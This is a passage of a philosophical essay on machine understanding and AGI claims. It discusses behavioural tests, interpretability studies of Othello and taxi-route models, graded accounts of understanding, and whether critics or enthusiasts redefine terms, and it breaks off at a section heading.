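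This is a real criterion, but it can only show that AGI has not arrived, since failing to find a suitable puzzle does not prove that none exists. It also depends on what "easy for regular humans" means, and that standard has shifted somewhat. Two people who tried the secret puzzles of version 1 scored 97 and 98 percent, at about half a minute per puzzle. Version 2 took people ten times as long. For version 3, a game qualified if two people out of ten could finish it. A game is larger than a single puzzle, so the times are not strictly comparable, but the foundation seems to need tasks that are harder for people in order to find ones that are hard for machines. Chollet's criterion implies that this would happen as AGI approached.

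After Astra, ARC Prize says it is exploring a next generation of tests for open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. Very few people can do either. A test that most people would fail might be useful for other purposes, but it could not show that machines still lack something regular humans find easy. If the foundation adopted such a test and still said that AGI had not arrived because machines failed it, it would have replaced Chollet's criterion, and the charge of moving the goalposts would be much harder to answer.

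## Requirements about mechanism: from what a system does to how it does it

Every version of ARC-AGI scores what a system does. Some skeptics think that no such score can settle whether the system understands, because a system might produce the right behaviour by the wrong internal process. They add a requirement about mechanism, that the behaviour come about in the right way. Enthusiasts tend to see this as the final goalpost move, in which skeptics respond to machines' success on tests by adopting a criterion that no test can check.

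### An objection older than the successes

Philosophers were making this demand long before any machine did well. In John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), as Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Machine understanding*, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives messages in Chinese and follows a book of instructions to work out suitable replies. People outside would think that the person understands Chinese, and Searle held that they would be wrong. Ned Block made a related point in 1981 with an imagined machine that could keep up a sensible conversation only because it looked up its replies in a table that already held an answer to everything anyone might say. Hardly anybody would call that intelligence.

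Searle, like Block, objected to behavioural tests before any program came near to passing one, so he wasn't moving the goalposts either. The case is less clear for someone who regarded the Turing test as decisive in 2020 and took up Block's argument after GPT-4.5 passed in 2025, because that person has replaced a criterion. It is odd that they accepted the argument only after the pass, but the fourth condition probably still clears them of moving the goalposts, since the argument was just as good before.

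Answering the two arguments requires different evidence. Block objects to one kind of machine, so researchers who show that a system is not a lookup table have answered him. Searle meant his rule book to stand for any program at all, including one that copies whatever goes on in a Chinese speaker's brain, so no discovery about the program inside a language model could satisfy him.

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language, strings of text, has no way to learn what the text means. They imagined an octopus that taps the cable between two islanders and learns to imitate one of them from patterns in the signals, but gives itself away when the other asks for help against a bear. They made this argument two years before ChatGPT, so it was not a retreat in response to it. The argument is more about where a system's abilities come from than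 about its inner workings, and it covers fewer systems than it used to. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that many of the most powerful models now handle images, audio or video as well as text, and that developers adjust them using human ratings of their answers.

### Two accounts, two extra demands and two programs

Chen and colleagues sort ideas about machine understanding into four families, two of which are complete accounts. On a model-based account, understanding consists in what a system has inside, such as representations that share the structure of the thing understood. On an ability-based account, it consists in what the system can do. The other two families are extra requirements that can be added to either account.

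Two further requirements for understanding concern causal history and experience. Under the first, what an image classifier understands when it labels a picture "class 949" depends partly on the fact that the training pictures with that label showed strawberries. Under the second, understanding something requires having experienced it. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is means that the girl hasn't experienced it, even if she can use the word correctly.

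To compare the four, Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite list of observations and answers 83 percent of the questions on a test correctly. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. It gets only 76 percent right, because the formula ignores air friction. Which program understands falling objects better?

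Someone who thinks understanding consists in a good score on this test has to choose LOOK-UP. But most people who favour an ability-based account also care about performance on new cases, and LOOK-UP has no answer for a time missing from its list. Suppose LOOK-UP gets every new question wrong and EQUATION scores 76 percent on old and new questions alike. If a fraction n of the questions is new, LOOK-UP scores 83 × (1 − n) percent. This is below 76 when n is greater than 0.084, so EQUATION comes out ahead if one question in eleven is new.

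The model-based account favours EQUATION regardless of the scores, because EQUATION contains the relation between time and distance, while LOOK-UP contains only pairs of numbers. However, the formula is false for anything falling through air, and some philosophers hold that understanding requires accurate representations. Others reply that scientists learn a great deal from idealisations such as frictionless planes.

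The test of causal history gives a mixed result. If the entries in LOOK-UP are real measurements, it has a direct link to actual falling objects, including the effects of air, but this supports only a narrow claim about those falls. Chen and colleagues don't specify where EQUATION came from, though its success suggests that real measurements shaped it at some point. The demand for experience gives no verdict on either program.

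In this example, a few new questions show what is wrong with LOOK-UP without looking inside the programs. This works because a table fails completely outside its entries and we know what the entries are. Nobody can easily tell which questions are new to a language model trained on much of the web, which is the best practical reason for wanting to look inside one.

### A network that tracks an Othello board

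*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to look inside a system. It uses the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 grid. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so someone who hears only the list of moves has to work out the current colour of each disc to know which moves are legal next.

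"Emergent World Representations" trained a small GPT model on 20 million games of random legal Othello moves, written as lists of squares, with no rules and no picture of the board. On games it had not seen, the model's top choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. A new copy was then trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. It still chose an illegal move only 0.02 percent of the time on the full range of games, so it can't have been looking up memorized games. For this one game, that rules out the kind of lookup system Block described.

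To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers used probes. A probe is a separate small program that learns to read some fact from the numbers inside the network, here whether a square is empty, black or white. The best probes got 1.7 percent of squares wrong, compared with about 26 percent for probes on an untrained network. The comparison is needed because a flexible enough probe can work out some of the board itself.

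A probe can also pick up information that the network contains but never uses. The researchers therefore altered the network's internal numbers until the probe reported a board with one disc changed, then let the network continue. They tested 1,000 positions that could arise in a legal game and 1,000 that could not. After the change, the network's list of legal moves contained 0.12 errors per position in the first set and 0.06 in the second, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 if the change had had no effect. The network was using its internal board to choose moves, even for boards that no legal game could produce.

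A skeptic can object that an expert could read the jet stream off the numbers in a climate model, yet nobody thinks the model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take this objection seriously. It had some force at first, because Li and colleagues could read the Othello board only with a complicated probe. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, always had error rates of at least 20 percent.

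In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used linear probes to test whether each disc on an Othello board belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. The probes then read the whole board almost perfectly, so the network did store the board in a simple form, but organized it by "mine" and "yours". In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99 percent accuracy without supervision.

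*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes from the probes and the interventions that the network has a "systematic understanding" of Othello and the state of the board. The claim about the board seems right to me only in the model-based sense, and the claim about Othello is too broad. Random games contain no strategy, so the network had no chance to learn how to win. It is safer to say that it understands the board and the legal moves, though even this understanding is uneven. Nanda and colleagues found that the network relied less on its model of the board near the end of a game, and they suspect that simpler rules are good enough when few squares are left.

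### A taxi model with an impossible map

The Manhattan experiment mentioned earlier suggests the opposite. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets and generated routes between intersections. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on a map with randomly altered distances, and some from random walks. All learned by predicting the next turn.

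The researchers thought the usual checks were too easy. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are rarely full. A model can likewise suggest legal turns without having a map.

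Their stricter test, called compression, takes pairs of different routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination still to reach. A model with a coherent map should allow exactly the same continuations after both routes. If it allows even one after the first route that it rules out after the second, the pair scores zero. The researchers also tested detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one.

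| Training routes | Legal next turns | Position read by a probe | Compression score (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 50% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random wanderings | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 97% |

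Of these measurements, only the probe examines the models' internals, and the models scored very well on it. The compression test and the reconstructed map use only the models' outputs, and they showed that something was wrong. Critics of behavioural tests often cite the impossible map as evidence about mechanism, which it is, but the researchers got it with a better behavioural test.

The map wasn't just the result of occasional slips, because a map drawn from correct routes, with errors introduced at the model's rate, came out much closer to the real one. The model trained on random routes is harder to interpret, since it failed half the compression tests but its performance barely dropped when half of its turns were replaced. A single bad continuation is enough to fail a test, so a score of 0.50 is compatible with a map good enough for most driving.

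Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The network trained on random games did well, but the one trained on championship games usually failed to treat two openings alike when they led to the same board. Older checks had shown little difference between the networks. Two quite different methods therefore support the claim that the first network has an internal board, while the championship network gives a reason to doubt that every network that plays legal moves has one.

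General-purpose models did worse on a small logic puzzle about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues but scored only 0.21 on compression, where the best of the eight models scored 0.53. These models are from 2024 or earlier, and the study did not test people on the puzzle.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to distinguish three kinds of understanding, each with its own kind of internal evidence. In the first, conceptual understanding, a model connects many descriptions of a thing to one internal representation. Their main example is a pattern that researchers found inside Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and reaches its strongest values only when the bridge is present. When the researchers set the pattern to ten times its normal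 maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude said it was the bridge. The pattern therefore affects what the model writes, although researchers still disagree about how reliably their methods identify the features a model really uses.

State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and updating them when things change. Beckmann and Queloz use Othello as their example of updating. Principled understanding means having a rule that covers many facts. Their example is a small network that a team led by Nanda trained to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 55 + 71 is 126 − 113 = 13.

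The network saw only some of the possible sums. At first it memorized them, and got nearly all of them right but few of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on the others rose to almost 100 percent. The researchers then worked out how it was adding. It turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a whole number, and uses the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum to add the angles of a and b. It then scores every possible answer c by

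cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is exactly 1 when c is correct. With k = 1, the wrong answer 14 gets 0.998, which is almost as good as the 1 for 13. With k = 2, the answer 13 also gets 1, and there is a false peak of 0.998 at 69. But 69 scores about −1 when k = 1, so adding the two scores gives it roughly 0 and gives 13 a total of 2. The network combines five values of k in this way, and only the right answer does well on all of them.

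In effect, this network began as LOOK-UP and became EQUATION. Its accuracy on new sums shot up only after the general method had formed, because the memorized answers got in the way at first. By switching off parts of the network, the researchers could detect the general method before it was visible in the test scores.

It is still unclear whether the network understands modular addition, since a pocket calculator also contains a correct general procedure for adding, and few people think it understands sums. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the network discovered its procedure, whereas engineers put the calculator's there. That is a plausible difference, but it concerns where the procedures came from, so their account seems to need something besides the internal structure.

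The same model can use a general procedure for one task and a crude rule of thumb for another, and perhaps both at once. A single example of either is therefore weak evidence about how the model does other tasks.

### When a mechanism requirement can be tested

A skeptic who demands the right mechanism should name the required structure and say how to detect it and what result would show that it is missing. The structure should also be one that people demonstrably have.

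*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) does well on the first point. It argues that true intelligence requires predicting the results of one's own actions, and it recommends models that take the current state and a proposed action as separate inputs and output the next state. Anyone can check whether a system is built this way. However, the paper acknowledges that this design is not sufficient, because a model trained only on passive observation can still learn spurious correlations. The taxi models suggest that the design isn't always necessary either. They were ordinary next-word predictors, and the one trained on random walks still coped when the researchers overruled half of its turns. Its advantage came from its training data, which fits the paper's remark that causal reasoning also depends on what a model is trained on.

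Other demands are much vaguer. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) accepts that language models can represent game states and geographical coordinates, but calls them "often reactive rather than truly predictive". It also cites failures at state tracking and multi-step reasoning, and success at those tasks would be a better requirement than being "truly" predictive.

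The hardest part is saying what would show that a system lacks the required mechanism. A probe may find nothing because it tests for the wrong thing. In 2022, the 20 percent error rate suggested that the Othello network had no simple representation of the board, but Nanda's team found one a year later by relabelling the discs. Probes can also make a system appear to have a coherent map when it doesn't, as they did with the taxi models. The compression test is better because it specifies a mistake that a system with a coherent map would not make.

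Researchers can sometimes test a claim about mechanism by changing the question. In one standard test of whether children and machines grasp other people's beliefs, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the character would be fooled. Keller and Eisenmann report that Pi and colleagues later found that many such errors went away when the text spelled out what transparency implies. The errors therefore came at least partly from failing to infer that the character could see the popcorn, rather than from an inability to represent beliefs.

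It is easy to forget that people must also meet any requirement about mechanism, because we seldom inspect one another's brains. We credit a friend with understanding because of what she says and does, and assume that her mind works roughly as ours does. That assumption is reasonable for friends but doubtful for language models, so it is fair to ask more of models, though not to ask for something that people lack. Vafa and colleagues compared their taxi models with the true map but not with taxi drivers, many of whom would probably contradict themselves about some part of Manhattan. Most people could not keep track of an Othello board from a spoken list of 60 moves. Most human understanding would fail a requirement for one perfectly coherent model with no rules of thumb. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls comparing machines with an idealized human "anthropofabulation", a term that Chen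 and colleagues mention.

A system also shouldn't be required to use the human method. Hardly anyone adds by rotating points around several circles, but the network that does so gets the sums right because its method is mathematically sound.

### Origin and experience

Requirements about origin or experience are different, because on their own they may not rule out any behaviour. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex over many conversations. Conversations with another Alex, similar in the relevant ways, would have left the program in exactly the same internal state, but the program has never met her. If causal history matters, the program understands the first Alex and not the second. It would still say the same things to both, and probing it would reveal the same internal structures, because the two cases differ only in the program's past.

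A skeptic who requires a system's words to have the right connection to what they refer to can check for it in records of how developers trained the system. The result may disappoint the skeptic, since some philosophers argue that language models already have the right connection to Napoleon, for example, because they learned from the writing of people who had it. Others reply that a real connection requires senses or an intention to communicate.

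Experience is harder to test for, because there is no widely accepted way to measure it. Each of us knows mainly from our own case that humans have it. A skeptic who holds that understanding love requires having felt it can deny that any future machine understands love, without ever contradicting the evidence or moving the goalposts.

A prediction that the machine will give bad advice about love needs an auxiliary assumption. Chen and colleagues suggest that experience might be the only way to build an accurate internal model of love. In that case the understanding is in the model and experience is only the way to get it, so a machine without experience should lack the model and make mistakes that reveal this. Bender and Koller's octopus argument also combines a general claim, about where meaning comes from, with a prediction that the octopus would have no useful advice about the bear. A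 reader can check that prediction against any system that has learned only from text.

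## Understanding as a matter of degree, and the charge of redefinition

If understanding requires a particular mechanism, it seems to be all or nothing, because a system either has the required structure or lacks it. But in everyday speech, people say that one student understands the tides better than another, or that a patient half understands a diagnosis, and many philosophers think such remarks can be literally true. If so, a skeptic who asks for more each time a machine succeeds may only be asking for a higher degree of something the machine already has.

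### Why philosophers think understanding comes in degrees

A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round may get credit in a classroom for understanding why the Earth orbits the Sun. The same answer would not earn that credit in a university astrophysics seminar, and a student who does well in the seminar might not earn it from a panel of experts. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, uses this example to show that people can refuse someone credit for understanding without implying that the person understands nothing. The child would understand just as much in the seminar as in the classroom, but listeners in the seminar expect a better explanation.

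The standard for understanding is higher in the seminar than it was in the classroom, much as skeptics now demand more of AI than they used to. Nobody thinks the seminar's standard is unfair, because it suits the setting, it applied before the child spoke, and anyone who wants to meet it can find out what it is.

Philosophers don't usually think that knowledge comes in degrees, as understanding does. A child whose parents tell her that faulty wiring caused a fire knows why the house burned, even if she has no idea how wiring starts a fire. To understand the fire, she has to see how the facts connect, and a person can see more or fewer of the connections. Huili Chen and colleagues, whose review compared the programs LOOK-UP and EQUATION, give the same reason for treating understanding as graded.

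Wei turns the idea into a formal logic, in which Uᵢⁿφ means that person i meets the nth standard for understanding why φ is true. Level 1 is minimal understanding, level 2 is everyday understanding, some higher level is typical of scientists, and a person with ideal understanding meets the standard at every finite level. Anyone who meets a higher standard also meets the lower ones. The logic can also express that one person understands why φ is true better than another does. But it can rank people's understanding only after someone has ordered the standards. Wei leaves open whether a more specific explanation is better than one that still holds when circumstances change, and people who argue about machines often disagree about this.

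### What a person can have more or less of

The standards are hard to put in order because someone can get better at understanding the tides in several ways.

| Dimension | Someone who has more of it |
|---|---|
| Breadth | can explain the tides on more coasts and connect them to more subjects |
| Depth | can derive the explanation from more basic principles |
| Robustness | still gets it right when the question is reworded or the coast is unfamiliar |
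| Counterfactuals | can say what would happen if the Moon were twice as far away |
| Grounding | has watched or measured the sea as well as read about it |

Huili Chen and colleagues illustrate depth with astronomy. A model that includes Newton's laws of motion is deeper than one with only Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. They also describe the philosopher James Woodward's view that grasping something means being able to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. Someone with a good grasp of the tides could work out that a Moon twice as far away would raise tides only about an eighth as high. Grounding is the requirement about origin, treated as a matter of degree. A system that learned about strawberries from pictures and words plausibly understands them better than one that learned from words alone.

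*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) gives an example of a high score without robustness. Google's model BERT came close to human accuracy on a test that asks which of two statements fits an argument. Other researchers found that words like "not" helped to give away the right statement. When they removed these clues from the questions, BERT did little better than guessing.

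Accounts of understanding differ in which dimensions they grade. *Explicating objectual understanding* grades three: how well a person can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified the person's commitment to it is. It also requires a person to be sufficiently committed to the theory to count as understanding at all. A skeptic can use a condition like this to argue that a language model isn't committed to any theory, so it doesn't understand the tides, for example, however well it scores on everything else. The graded view therefore doesn't refute a skeptic who denies that a machine meets the conditions for having any degree of understanding.

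### Kinds as well as degrees

In 2021, Mitchell was unconvinced by language models' success on Winograd schemas. A year later, she and Krakauer proposed that machines may have their own kinds of understanding. In their account, people understand things through concepts and compact models of cause and effect, which they can build from little data. Language models use statistical patterns on a scale no person could manage. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call these patterns "spurious" if they gave a machine abilities equivalent to human understanding. They suggest that AI has probably produced "new species in a larger zoo of related concepts", and mention AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as a possible example.

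*Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer's survey does not define understanding or explain how to evaluate it. That makes their idea of a zoo hard to dispute, but they did expect language models to do better on problems that require enormous amounts of recorded knowledge, and people to do better on problems with little prior knowledge and strong causal mechanisms. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are close to the second kind, so unless practice explains most of GPT-6 Astra's success at them, the expectation looks weaker now than it did in 2022.

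In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, writes that human understanding mostly builds up smoothly from beginner to expert, while AI systems can solve research-level mathematics problems and still answer that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. A teacher who hears a pupil explain a hard problem well can safely assume that the pupil can do the easy ones. Because the dimensions of understanding tend to rise together in people, one word and often one exam are enough. A machine can be strong on one dimension and weak on another, so two people who look at different dimensions of the same system can reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

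### Two systems and two sets of weights

Suppose we want to know which of two systems understands the tides better. System A is a large language model trained on nearly everything written about the sea. System B is a smaller program trained on tide gauge readings from one coast. These are invented scores out of 10 on four of the dimensions.

| | Breadth | Counterfactuals | Robustness | Grounding |
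|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| System B | 3 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

Neither system dominates the other, meaning that neither is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. To get an overall verdict, we have to give each dimension a weight, multiply each score by its weight and add the results.

| Weights, in the same order | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
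| 0.25 each | 5.25 | 5.75 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 | 4.3 | 6.6 |

An enthusiast who likes A can choose the first row and a skeptic can choose the last, and both will have calculated correctly. A's lead over B is 6b + c − 4r − 5g, where the letters are the weights on breadth, counterfactuals, robustness and grounding. If the other three share the remaining weight equally, A wins whenever b is more than about 0.31. If A had scored at least as high as B on all four, no choice of positive weights could have put B ahead.

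The scales matter as much as the weights, because scoring grounding out of 20 instead of 10 has the same effect as doubling its weight. The method of combining the scores also matters. A skeptic might say that a system understands the tides only if it scores at least 5 on every dimension, in which case neither A nor B understands them.

The obvious rule is to set the dimensions, scales, weights and method before anyone has seen the scores. Anyone who changes them later needs a reason that doesn't depend on the scores. Otherwise, the weights only reflect which system that person already preferred.

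The rule doesn't specify the weights, but the purpose of the system often determines them. Huili Chen and colleagues suggest that performance may matter most in a tool, while researchers who study an AI to learn from it might care more about what is inside it, and for a therapist or companion its history and experience may matter too. A harbour master needs reliable answers about one coast, so she should weight robustness heavily and would pick B. A school that wants a tutor for general questions about the sea would weight breadth and pick A, without disagreeing with her about anything.

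When people can't agree in advance on how to weight the criteria for understanding, they can still publish the range of weights for which their verdict holds. For example, an opponent can check the claim that "A understands the tides better than B if breadth counts for more than 31 percent and the other criteria count equally."

### Does grading the question settle it?

Some researchers hope that treating understanding as a matter of degree will end an unproductive dispute. A 2022 survey reported by Mitchell and Krakauer asked language researchers whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of 480 people, 51 percent agreed and 49 percent disagreed. If understanding comes in degrees, some people with the same expectations of a model may have answered differently only because they disagreed about how much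 understanding counts as non-trivial. For a similar reason, Huili Chen and colleagues want the public to stop asking yes-or-no questions about machine understanding.

The less hopeful reading is that the graded view always leaves skeptics another missing dimension to point to. Any system that isn't equally good at everything has a weakest dimension, and a skeptic can always say that this is the one that matters. When developers improve it, another becomes the weakest. This is especially easy for a skeptic who requires a minimum score on every dimension, because adding a dimension can make that test harder but never easier, whereas with a weighted average it might raise a system's score.

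Enthusiasts can use the same trick in reverse by judging a system on its best dimension. They can also say that a system understands "to some degree", which is nearly impossible to refute if the degree can be as low as they like. By that standard, even a pocket calculator might understand sums.

I think the graded view helps only people who fix their list of the dimensions of understanding. A skeptic who can keep adding dimensions is harder to refute than one with a yes-or-no test, because a machine could at least pass the test. New dimensions aren't always excuses, though, since some, like the student's unspoken condition for friendship, were part of people's judgements all along.

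### Barring the word

Some arguments about whether a machine understands may be only about the word "understands". In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises entirely from a disagreement about what a word means. The standard example is William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps facing him from the opposite side. People who argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel agree about where both were at every moment. They differ only over whether "going round" something means passing to the north, east, south and west of it or passing in front of it, beside it and behind it.

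He proposes a simple test in which both sides stop using the word and see whether they can state anything they still disagree about that is part of the original argument. Roughly, a narrower disagreement is part of the original one if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to settle the original in the same way. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to dispute without the word "planet", whereas an argument about whether someone is a murderer can usually continue as an argument about what he did.

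Suppose a skeptic and an enthusiast argue about whether System A understands the tides, and we forbid them to use "understand", "grasp" or "comprehend". The skeptic might say that A will give wrong answers about unfamiliar coasts. We should then ask whether she would concede if A got them all right. If she would, they disagree about something they can settle by asking A new questions. If she wouldn't, she has some other objection and shouldn't present A's mistakes as the reason for the disagreement.

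She might reply that the mistakes are only evidence of something else, such as the lack of any internal model of the Moon's position. That is also a claim about the world, and researchers can look for such a model with probes and with tests like Vafa's. Or she might say that A has never seen the sea. If the enthusiast already agrees with that, the only remaining dispute is whether "understanding" includes having seen the sea.

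Chalmers suggests using subscripts in such cases. Let understanding₁ be the ability to answer new and counterfactual questions reliably, and understanding₂ be that ability plus experience of the thing itself. The skeptic and the enthusiast may agree that A has a fair amount of understanding₁ and no understanding₂. They may still have a real disagreement, for example if the skeptic thinks that only a system with understanding₂ can give safe advice about swimming off a beach.

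Some concepts may be so basic that nobody can state a disagreement about them in other words, and Chalmers warns that the test can then make a real dispute look verbal. He thinks this is rare, but experience is a plausible example. A skeptic who believes a machine without experience is missing something, but cannot say what else experience would change, isn't necessarily quibbling over a word.

Verbal disputes can also have serious consequences. Chalmers mentions laws and contracts, and Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI about declaring AGI is one such contract. Huili Chen and colleagues give the example of an AI psychiatrist that prescribes medicine for anxiety. People who agree on every fact about the system might still disagree about whether to allow it, because some think it understands anxiety and others don't.

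### A vague word seen from close up

"AGI" has the same problem as "understanding", and people have argued about it more openly. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She writes in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* that the term was useful in the early 2000s, when every AI system did one narrow thing and AGI meant something far more general. The exact definition hardly mattered then, because no system was close to matching people at most cognitive tasks, outperforming them at most valuable work or learning new skills efficiently. Today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others. Toner cites claims from April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while other serious people said it was at least a decade away.

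Arguments about what "understanding" means would become more common as AI improves even if nobody changed their definition. In 1990, a skeptic who meant breadth and one who meant experience could agree that machines understood nothing, and neither had reason to ask what the other meant. Once machines have breadth, the two disagree. The increase in arguments is therefore poor evidence that anyone is arguing in bad faith, but it is poor evidence of good faith too, since a vague word lets people choose whichever meaning suits them.

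Toner's remedy is to name a specific milestone, such as AI that is as adaptable as people or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. A commenter on *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers it an advantage that specific terms make it easier for events to prove a person wrong.

### The charge running the other way

Skeptics also accuse enthusiasts of redefinition. In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen published a comment in Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, and answered yes. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems that are generally intelligent.

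Their criterion, as quoted by the critic Eryk Salvaggio, is "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance in them. What counts as sufficient depends on clear cases of general intelligence. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, the second includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judge that the best language models have reached the first two, and don't require the third because few people reach it.

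This account treats understanding as a matter of degree with a cut-off, and the reason for the cut-off would be just as good if the models had failed. But it leaves a lot to judgement. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, asks how anyone can tell strong performance from superficial engagement in a system that engineers built to produce convincing language. He calls it circular to evaluate a system with the same tests used to build it. This is a good objection to relying on conversation, which developers train for directly. It is a weaker objection to relying on computer code, and Salvaggio himself says a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

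Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in Nature and published a longer version on Marcus's blog. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that the claim depends on redefining what AGI has historically meant. They say the original idea was flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that it "remained broadly stable for many years". They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments, and Ben Goertzel, who in 2014 emphasized open-ended learning. They also cite a 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks and others that requires dependable generalization and resistance to systematic failure.

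They have a point, because the criterion Salvaggio quotes includes breadth but doesn't explicitly require a system to cope with novelty or avoid systematic failure. The older definitions, though, don't settle the matter as neatly as they suggest. Legg and Hutter's definition, as they describe it, is of a quantity that a system can have more or less of. It sets no threshold, so nobody can say whether machines meet it without adding one.

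The history was also less stable than they claim. Toner lists an older definition by Cassio Pennachin and Goertzel that requires a program to have its own thoughts, worries and feelings. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart found in *Unsocial Intelligence* that definitions of AGI rest on a range of incompatible values and assumptions. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. He treats generality and level as separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow and the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Anyone who used "AGI" mainly as the opposite of narrow AI could reasonably say that it arrived with those models. In the blog post *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher complains that the Nature comment slips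 from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because readers bring all of these other definitions to "AGI".

So Chen, Belkin and colleagues did not move the goalposts. They used a weaker criterion than the ones their critics prefer, but nobody has shown that they ever held a stronger one. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also write that "some" have tried to redefine AGI, which is as vague as the complaint that "we" keep raising the bar for machines. Quattrociocchi and colleagues haven't moved the goalposts either, since two of the definitions they rely on are older than any successful chatbot. Goertzel, whom they cite, still agrees with their verdict. He told Musser in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

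If we forbid both sides to say "AGI" or "general intelligence", they agree about a good deal. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that the models do very well on benchmarks, write fluently on many subjects and have in some cases solved open problems in mathematics. The two sides disagree about whether this is enough to count as general intelligence, which is a verbal question. They may also disagree about how well the models cope with situations that differ a little from their tests, which is a factual one. Chalmers would call this a partly verbal dispute.

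Some of the evidence Quattrociocchi and colleagues offer on the factual part is weak. They cite two 2023 studies of which workplace tasks AI could do, but the models had improved a great deal by 2026. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. That estimate depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do.

The best evidence from Quattrociocchi and colleagues is an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often gave the same final ratings as the people but used different criteria. When the evidence about a source was mixed or incomplete, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give a confident rating. The researchers take this as a sign that the models lack real judgement. It would be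 more useful to know how often those confident ratings are wrong, which researchers can find out by checking ratings of sources whose record is already known.

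## Does a lack of understanding predict anything about capability?

Skeptics disagree about whether a lack of understanding affects what a model can do, including how often its confident ratings are wrong. *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a Quanta Magazine interview with Melanie Mitchell, claims in its introduction that whether a model reasons or only produces text that looks like reasoning determines what people can trust it to do and how closely they need to supervise it. Other skeptics think a machine could do everything a person does without understanding any of it.

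### Three views of what follows

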